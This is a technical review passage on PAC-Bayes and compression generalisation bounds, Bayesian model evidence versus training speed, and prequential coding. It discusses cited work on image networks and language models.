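Lotfi and colleagues themselves warn against using the last column to explain generalisation. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network on 80 per cent of the images, centred the prior on it and computed the bound on the other 20 per cent. They got the best bound by leaving the network unchanged in the second stage. This amounts to testing the network on 10,000 held-out images, which shows that it generalises but not why.

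The 58.2 per cent bound covers all of the learning, but it applies to a network that compression has made less accurate. The compressed network's size of 1.2 kilobytes, or about 6,800 nats, adds roughly 26 percentage points to the bound under the square-root formula. The rest of the bound is training error, so the network must get about a third of its training images wrong. By comparison, the single SGD network in the cold-posterior experiments had a test error of 7.8 per cent.

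Compression bounds also suit SWA, because its result is a single network. Wilson notes that flatter solutions are easier to compress, since small changes to their weights hardly affect the loss. If averaging allowed each weight to be stored with one fewer bit, the code would be 0.69 nats shorter per weight. Lotfi and colleagues did not test averaged weights, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

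### Language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful bounds for pre-trained language models, the largest of which had nearly a billion weights, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct next token a probability close to zero, so they smoothed the predictions to limit the loss. The larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

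However, the heavily compressed models generated poor text, and the method gave vacuous bounds for larger models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) improved the method by treating each token, rather than each document, as a training example. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the proof uses martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences in which each item can depend on earlier ones. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, after milder compression that preserves the quality of the text.

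A rough calculation shows why the number of examples matters. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bits each, takes about 97 billion nats to describe. If we count each of two trillion training tokens as an example, the square-root term is 16 per cent of the loss's range, but it rises to 490 per cent if we count documents of 1,000 tokens instead.

### Bounds from a noisy trajectory

When training adds noise to the weights, a KL can also be calculated directly from the trajectory. One example is Langevin dynamics without weight decay, with step size ε, full gradient g(w) and added noise of variance 2ε/n. We can compare it with a process that starts from the same random weights and adds similar noise but uses no gradients. This second process never uses the data, so the distribution of its final weights is a valid prior.

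In one step, the two processes differ by a shift of εg(w). Two Gaussians with variance 2ε/n that differ by this shift have a KL of εn‖g(w)‖²/4. The KL between the final weights cannot exceed the sum over all steps, averaged over runs:

KL(Q‖P) ≤ (n/4) Σ ε‖g(w_t)‖²

With small steps and little noise, Σ ε‖g(w_t)‖² is roughly the total fall in the training loss. If the loss falls from 2.3 (the value for guessing among ten classes) to nearly zero, the square-root term is about √(2.3/8), or 0.54. This calculation does not use the number of weights.

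In practice the sum is larger, because the injected noise keeps raising the loss and the gradients keep lowering it, which adds to the sum at every step. The bound therefore gets worse as training continues, even after the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. Raising the noise temperature lowers the KL but worsens the fit. Ordinary SGD doesn't inject this noise, and its batch noise can't replace it, because the same calculation gives an infinite KL if the gradient shifts the weights in a direction that has no noise.

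### The posterior as the best choice of Q

So far Q has come from some training method. We can also ask which Q gives the lowest bound. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, use a version without the square root:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + (1/λ)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ)

Here λ is a positive number chosen in advance, and Ψ does not depend on Q. Minimising the bound over Q therefore means minimising λ times the average training loss plus KL(Q‖P). If ℓ(w) is the training loss at w, this sum equals

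KL(Q‖Q\*) − ln Z, where Q\*(w) = P(w)e^(−λℓ(w))/Z

and Z is the constant that makes Q\* add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal, so the best choice is Q = Q\*.

If the loss is the negative log likelihood (NLL) and λ = n, then e^(−nℓ(w)) is the likelihood, so Q\* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior and Z is the evidence. With λ = n/T, Q\* is a tempered posterior whose prior keeps its original width. The square-root bound leads to distributions of the same form, but the loss is the error rate and λ depends on the KL.

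The coin from the first section illustrates this. Its three hypotheses had equal prior probability, and the data were HHHT.

| Choice of Q | Average −ln likelihood | KL from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best hypothesis, 0.8 | 2.28 | 1.10 | 3.38 |
| The prior | 3.37 | 0 | 3.37 |
| The posterior | 2.56 | 0.30 | 2.86 |

The posterior fits the tosses slightly worse than the best single hypothesis but stays much closer to the prior. Its sum, 2.86, is the negative log evidence. The square-root bound weighs the same two quantities differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) explains that the log evidence subtracts the whole KL, while the bound uses the square root of the KL per example.

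This link supports Bayesian posteriors but not cold ones. For a loss between a and b, Germain and colleagues show that the term Ψ/λ is at most λ(b − a)²/(2n). At T = 1 this bound is (b − a)²/2, however much data there is. The bound shrinks with more data if λ = √n, which means T = √n, or about 224 for 50,000 examples. Cooling below T = 1 makes the bound larger than (b − a)²/2. This is a worst-case bound, so it does not show that cold posteriors predict badly, but the improvements from cooling need another explanation.

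*A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023) studies the coldest case, in which the posterior contains only models that fit the training data exactly. It uses a function R to represent everything that leads training to one exact fit rather than another, and assumes that training finds the exact fit with the lowest R. Cooling the likelihood before the prior makes the posterior concentrate on that solution. Cooling the prior first would make it concentrate at the overall minimum of R, regardless of the data.

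Their bound has four main parts:

- how far R at the solution is above its overall minimum
- the sharpness of the solution, measured by how strongly the outputs on the training data respond to changes in the weights
- the curvature of R along the set of exact fits
- the noise in the data

The bound shows how a flat solution and a well-matched R could both help an interpolating network generalise. But it is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for a particular dataset, and nobody knows R for a real network. It also assumes a smooth model and squared error, and its prior is not strictly independent of the data because the prior's temperature depends on the trained solution.

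### What the bound leaves out about averaging

All these bounds apply to the average loss of single draws from Q. For NLL and squared error, the averaged prediction never has a higher loss than that, so the bounds also hold for it, but they don't include the improvement from disagreement between draws. For classification error, Germain and colleagues note that a majority vote can have up to twice the average error, or no error even when the average model is barely better than a coin flip. For example, if three models err on separate thirds of the inputs, each has an error of 33 per cent, but their majority vote is always right.

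*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) argues that this omission makes the Bayesian posterior a poor choice for prediction when no model is exactly right. One example is linear regression with models that assume too little noise. Suppose the true noise variance is 1, but every model assumes 0.25. With unlimited data, the posterior settles on the correct line, but its predictions still have a variance of only 0.25. Averaging many parallel lines whose intercepts have a variance of 0.75 would give the prediction the correct total variance of 1.

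| Choice of Q | Average NLL of single lines | NLL of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The correct line only | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Lines with spread-out intercepts | 3.73 | 1.42 |

The ordinary bound controls the first column, so it favours the single line. The spread-out lines do much better in the second column, which measures the quality of the averaged prediction. The bound's preference for the single line is the same collapse onto one hypothesis as in Minka's example of the three circles.

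Masegosa adds the missing term. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and let m be the largest such probability given by any of the models. Then

NLL of the averaged prediction ≤ average NLL − V

where V is the average over test examples of Var(p)/(2m²), and the variance is over models drawn from Q. Take two networks that give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average NLL is 0.65. The variance is 0.09, so V = 0.09/(2 × 0.81) = 0.06 and the bound is 0.60. A tighter variant gives 0.56. The averaged prediction, 0.6, has an NLL of 0.51, so even the tighter variant recovers only about two thirds of the benefit.

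The corresponding PAC-Bayes bound uses the training data to estimate both the average NLL and V, and adds a KL term. Minimising it produces a distribution that fits the data while keeping its members different. Masegosa tested this with networks of 20 hidden units on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. All members of an ensemble started from the same weights and saw the same batches, so only the V term could make them differ. These ensembles had a lower test NLL than a single network. A version that fitted a Gaussian instead of an ensemble did not improve on the single network in CIFAR-10 classification.

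Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, extend the result to other losses:

ensemble loss ≤ α(average loss − diversity)

Here α is 1 for squared error and NLL, and 4 for the error of a majority vote. For squared error the two sides are equal. Diversity is lower when the models' errors are correlated. This is consistent with averaging checkpoints from one run helping less than averaging independent runs.

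The factor of 4 makes the voting version of the bound weak. In the earlier example of three models that each err independently on 20 per cent of inputs, the vote was wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. The models' diversity is 0.107, so the bound is 4 × (0.2 − 0.107), or 37 per cent. The simpler rule that a vote's error is at most twice the models' average error gives 40 per cent. If the models made nearly identical mistakes, the diversity bound would approach 80 per cent and the simpler rule would give the tighter bound.

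Masegosa also points out that his PAC-Bayes bound contains a term that depends on the unknown distribution that generates the data. The term doesn't change with Q, so it does not affect which Q is best, but it means the bound can't be calculated directly. The theory explains why disagreement between models helps and how to train for it, but it doesn't give a guaranteed limit on the test loss of a particular ensemble.

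### Do the bounds explain benign overfitting and double descent?

Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and related bounds already account for deep learning behaviour that many researchers find mysterious, including double descent and benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. He attributes both to soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions without ruling out the others. For example, a high-degree polynomial with stronger penalties on its higher-order terms fits a straight line when the data allow it, but can also fit pure noise.

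He is right that the bounds succeed where older theories fail. Older measures of complexity depend on everything a class of models could fit, so they are vacuous for any network that can memorise random labels. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the result of training. Lotfi and colleagues also prove that any network that fits random labels cannot be compressible. Reproducing the last section's 50,000 random labels typically takes a description of at least 115,000 nats, so the square-root term alone is at least 107 per cent.

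The same reasoning limits what the bounds can establish about benign overfitting. Suppose we replace 20 per cent of the labels with random ones. Given the true labels, the noisy labels still contain 0.87 nats of information per image, or 43,000 nats in total. Any distribution over models that fit all the noisy labels must have a KL divergence from the prior of at least 43,000 nats on average, whatever the prior. The square-root bound on the error on similarly noisy test labels is then at least 66 per cent, while a classifier that always gave the true label would have an error of 18 per cent. The bound therefore cannot show that fitting the noise was harmless, even if it was.

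The bound is much lower for models that don't fit the noise, because those models need far less information. PAC-Bayes theory is therefore better at explaining why a Bayesian posterior avoids fitting noise than why a network that has fitted noise still predicts well. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that researchers understand about 95 per cent of double descent, but say that explaining when overfitting is benign in models other than least squares is still a big unsolved challenge.

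Wilson explains double descent by arguing that once a network can fit the data, extra weights increase the volume of flat, compressible solutions. He cites a plot by Lotfi and colleagues in which the bound itself rises and then falls as a ResNet-18 gets wider. Lotfi and colleagues obtained this curve only "under select conditions", with the length of w fixed at 35,000, and they expect the bound to worsen again for still wider networks. When they varied the width of a smaller network and chose the best compression each time, the bound was best when the network had slightly more weights than training examples, and worsened beyond that. Their later bounds for language models improve with model size, which supports Wilson's argument, but those models are a different case from image networks that pass an interpolation threshold.

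Even a PAC-Bayes bound that follows the same trend as the test error leaves much of that error unexplained. A bound that falls from 80 to 60 per cent is compatible with an actual error that rises from 5 to 10 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best bound with a fixed prior and the error of a good network is far larger than any gain from averaging checkpoints.

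## Does fast training indicate high Bayesian evidence?

A training run may also help us choose between models, where "model" now means an architecture together with its prior. The Bayesian score for a model is its evidence p(D), which also appears in some PAC-Bayes bounds. Computing it directly means averaging the likelihood over the prior, which is infeasible for a large network. But we can also write the log evidence as a sum over the training examples, and that sum closely resembles the area under a training curve. If the two matched, we could get the evidence from an ordinary training run with almost no extra computation.

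### The chain rule

For two examples, p(D₁, D₂) = p(D₁) p(D₂|D₁). Applying this rule to one example after another and taking logarithms gives

log p(D) = Σ log p(D_i|D_<i)

where D_<i means all the examples before example i. Each term is the log of the probability that BMA gives to example i, using the posterior from the earlier examples. So if a Bayesian predictor meets the examples one at a time, predicts each one and then updates on it, its losses add up to exactly −log p(D).

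For the coin that landed HHHT, the predicted probability of heads starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.62 after the first head and 0.69 after the second. The final tail has a predicted probability of 0.27.

| Toss | Probability given by BMA | −log of that probability | Average −log over single hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.842 |
| H | 0.62 | 0.478 | 0.565 |
| H | 0.69 | 0.366 | 0.409 |
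| T | 0.27 | 1.326 | 1.415 |
| Total | | 2.86 | 3.23 |

The product 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.69 × 0.27 is about 0.057. Calculating the mean of the three likelihoods directly gives the same result, 0.1713/3, or about 0.057. The order of the tosses doesn't matter. For THHH, the product is 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.5 × 0.60, which is also about 0.057.

### A bound from single networks

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights at a time, so it can't supply the full average at each step. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, use single draws instead. If w_i is a draw from the posterior given the first i − 1 examples, then

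log p(D) ≥ Σ E[log p(D_i|w_i)]

because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The last column of the coin table shows this bound, with the sign reversed. A model whose posterior predicts well after only a few examples has a small sum of losses, which is the sense in which fast learning goes with high evidence.

The gap between the two sides is the sum of the KL divergences from each posterior to the next, 0.37 for the coin. It is larger for models that learn more from each example, so the bound can rank models wrongly. For example, a rival model might assume the coin is fair and never learn. After the eight tosses HHHTHHHT, its negative log evidence is 5.55, against 5.34 for the model with three hypotheses, so the evidence favours the three-hypothesis model. But the bound gives that model 5.85, which reverses the ranking. Averaging the probabilities of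 several draws before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

For linear regression, Lyle and colleagues compute the bound as follows:

1. Draw starting weights from the prior, and add random noise to the labels used for training.
2. Record the squared error on the next example, divided by twice the noise variance.
3. Add that example to the training set and run gradient descent to convergence, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values.
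4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every example and add up the recorded errors.

With this penalty, which anchored ensembles also use, the weights at the end of step 3 are an exact sample from the posterior, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the bound, up to a constant. The same holds for infinitely wide networks under a modified form of gradient descent.

The estimators were tested on three linear problems. In one, the first 15 of each example's 30 features were noisy copies of the label and the rest were pure noise. Each model used the first k features, and the true evidence and all the estimates were highest at k = 15. The true evidence and the estimates were also highest for the same model in each of the other two problems, which were choosing a prior variance and choosing a length scale for telling handwritten zeros from ones.

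### From linear models to SGD

The argument for real networks has several steps, with different degrees of support:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The log evidence is a sum of log predictions | Exact for any Bayesian model |
| Posterior draws give a lower bound | Proved |
| Gradient descent produces posterior draws | Proved for linear and infinitely wide models, trained to convergence after each new example |
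| The bound ranks models as the evidence does | Observed in three linear problems, false in general |
| Summed SGD losses play the same role in finite networks | Conjecture |
| Higher evidence means better generalisation | Disputed |

Lyle and colleagues present the fifth step as a conjecture. They reason that a low sum of training losses shows that the update from one batch also helps on other batches. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks of several sizes on FashionMNIST and compared each network's summed training loss with its test loss. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. When they trained a weighted combination of the networks, SGD also gave more weight to those with lower test loss.

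*Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (Ru, Schut and colleagues, 2020) compares summed training loss with validation accuracy as a way to rank network designs. Architecture search, the automated search for a good design, needs a quick way to score candidates. In one test, candidates inherited weights from a large shared network and trained for another 100 to 300 batches. On one collection of designs, the rank correlation between summed training loss and test accuracy after full separate training was 0.70 to 0.85, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for validation accuracy at the same point. On a much larger collection, both correlations were lower, at 0.30 to 0.34 for summed training loss and 0.06 to 0.11 for validation accuracy.

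These results make summed loss a useful early indicator, but they don't support the Bayesian reading of it. When Ru and colleagues varied how many epochs to include, the most recent epoch alone worked best, whereas the chain rule gives the earliest examples the same weight as the latest. The mean loss over one epoch is a less noisy measure of training loss than the loss on a single batch. They report that summed training losses ranked networks better than summed validation losses, which they take as a sign that speed matters in itself. The indicator weakened once networks began to overfit, and they recommend validation accuracy when there is enough compute for long training. All the candidates in a comparison also shared training settings. A different learning rate would change the speed of training without changing the prior or the data, so it can't change the evidence.

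### When the evidence picks the worse predictor

The last step in the table would be doubtful even if we could compute the evidence exactly. After HHHT, the fair-coin model has evidence 0.0625, compared with 0.057 for the model with three hypotheses. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.8. The model with three hypotheses now predicts heads with probability 0.67 and has an expected loss of 0.54 on the next toss, compared with 0.69 for the fair-coin model. The worse predictor has the higher evidence because the evidence includes the predictions the better model made while it was still learning the coin's bias.

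Sanae Lotfi and colleagues object in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the evidence measures how probable the data were under the prior, while generalisation depends on the posterior. In one example, they estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Widening the prior on the mean keeps lowering the evidence but soon has little effect on the posterior predictions. For data near the prior's centre, raising the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 lowers the log evidence by about 2.3 nats, nearly all of it on the first observation. The two models' predictions for the second observation have variances of 1.99 and 2.00. A model with a vague prior can therefore learn faster than a model with a narrow, badly placed prior and still have lower evidence. Lyle and colleagues had written that faster-training models obtain higher evidence, which holds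 only if the models start with equally good predictions.

In another example, the true function is a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order nine, with small coefficients for the higher orders. Given 100 noisy points, a model with all nine orders fits much better than one with three, but its log evidence is 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. The larger model predicts better from about 50 points onwards, but its evidence stays lower until there are 297. This happens because the prior gives all the coefficients the same expected size. With a prior that shrinks the higher orders, the nine-order model makes nearly the same predictions and has much higher evidence.

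Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 convolutional and residual neural network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior, the estimated evidence correlated positively with test accuracy. The correlation became increasingly negative as they widened the prior, although the prior hardly affected accuracy. This is a weaker objection to the Bayesian evidence itself than the exact examples are, because they estimated the evidence with a Laplace approximation, which covers only one basin and heavily penalises the number of weights. Tuning a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again.

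Even when the evidence isn't being approximated, learning quickly from few examples can also be a misleading guide to how well a model will perform with more data. DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet outperformed ResNet-18 and VGG19 on small subsets of CIFAR-10 but ranked below them with more data.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) accepts that faster training need not mean higher evidence, but defends using the evidence to choose models, citing its PAC-Bayes guarantees and good practical record. It calls the debate far from concluded. The guarantees and the counterexamples are compatible, because a guarantee for a model with high evidence doesn't mean that a model with lower evidence predicts worse.

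### Leaving out the early predictions

If the early terms cause the trouble, one remedy is to drop them. The conditional evidence keeps only the terms from example m onwards:

log p(D_≥m|D_<m) = Σ log p(D_i|D_<i), summed from i = m to n

The conditional marginal likelihood scores a posterior that has already learned from m − 1 examples. Unlike the full evidence, it depends on the order of the data. For example, given the first two coin tosses, the last two have probability 0.18 in the order HHHT but 0.30 in the order THHH, so averaging over several orders makes sense.

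With m = 85 in the wave example, the conditional evidence favours the ninth-order model. The published scores are 28.9 and 11.45, but the first is probably a misprint, because it is the same as the full log evidence and 16 points with that much noise cannot give a score above about 22. In the comparison of architectures, the conditional evidence correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and temperature scaling brought them closer to the trend.

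The conditional evidence is close to ordinary validation, since it scores predictions on one part of the data after training on the rest. A forum thread, *Cross-validation vs. marginal likelihoods*, quotes a proof that the full evidence is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set. The dispute is then about which training-set sizes should count. Someone who will deploy the model after training on all n examples cares about sizes near n, but scoring only those sizes leaves few held-out examples, which makes the result noisy.

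No choice of m is safe in general. *Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) compares models that have a poor prior for the data but can represent the truth well with models that have a good prior but represent the truth badly. Their learning curves cross, and if they cross late, the area under the curve can favour the model that ends up worse, even when only part of the curve is counted. Both summed training loss and conditional evidence failed in this way in a simple binary regression task.

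### One pass or many

The chain rule requires the model to predict each example before learning from it. A second pass through the data breaks this condition. If we show the coin model HHHT again, it assigns the sequence a probability of 0.084 instead of 0.057, because it has already updated on those tosses. A network that has memorised random labels has almost no loss on later passes, so summing the loss over many epochs can reward memorisation.

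In a single pass over new data, the summed loss equals the length of a code for the data, even for SGD. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this method, called prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the next label using the network's predicted probabilities, which takes about −log₂ p bits if the network gave that label probability p, and both then make the same training update. The receiver can recover all the labels and the final network without receiving any weights. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) stresses, the loss on each batch must be computed before the network trains on it.

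Multiplying these predictions gives a proper probability distribution over all possible sets of labels. The summed loss is therefore the negative log probability that the training procedure, including its starting weights and optimiser, assigns to the data. This probability is a kind of evidence, but it is not the network's evidence under a chosen prior. It changes with the learning rate and the order of the data.

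Several papers from 2026 use the same sum to measure how complex the trained model is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the final model's loss on the same data and treats the rest, which is the area of the loss curve above its final level, as the model's description length. By this measure, a simple model is one that training finds quickly, but it need not have high evidence or predict well. For example, the fair-coin model has a description length of zero because it never learns anything.

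Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tested this measure on 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They split the data into 40 growing blocks, trained on the earlier blocks before predicting each new one, and subtracted the final training loss. The result had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for a SWAG-based estimate of the information in the weights. Some of the high correlation follows from how the measure is defined, because the loss on each new block is a test loss for the network trained on the earlier ones. The measure also predicts the gap rather than the test error, which can be high even when the gap is zero, as in a network that learns nothing.

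Their theory adds little support. It requires a condition on the training algorithm that they cannot check directly, and their bound for deterministic training never excludes any test error, even 100%. The bound includes a term for describing which examples were in the training set. With m training and n test examples, there are C(m+n, m) possible splits, and this term alone makes the bound allow any outcome with a probability of at least 1/C(m+n, m). If there are n errors in total, a random split puts all of them in the test set with exactly that probability.

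Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out a different problem with using the summed loss to measure a model's size. Its expected value is

Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P\*‖P_t)]

where H is the entropy of each batch, P\* is the true distribution and P_t is the model at step t. Even a perfect predictor pays the first term. It cancels when we compare two models on the same data, but it makes the code far too long as a description of either one. For language models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed weights. Subtracting the final loss gives a smaller number, but no longer a valid code.

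Their alternative trains a student network on text that the student generates. A teacher, which trains on real data, selects the samples the student learns from, and the code records only those selections. Each step takes roughly KL(Q_t‖P_t) bits, where Q_t is the teacher and P_t the student, so the total is close to the area between the teacher's and student's loss curves. This code was one to two orders of magnitude shorter per token than the prequential one. However, it describes the student rather than the teacher.

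The code stays valid when the teacher repeats its data, so it can be used to measure the effect of repetition. With 100 million tokens of real text, the training loss kept falling over several epochs, but the code length grew fast enough that the PAC-Bayes bound was best after about one epoch.

Larger students needed shorter codes to reach a given loss because they learned more from each sample. As Qiu and colleagues increased an ensemble with averaged predictions from one member to eight, the code needed to match a single network's final loss also became shorter, even though the number of weights grew eightfold. They attribute part of these reductions to the extra computation that larger models and ensembles use for encoding and decoding.
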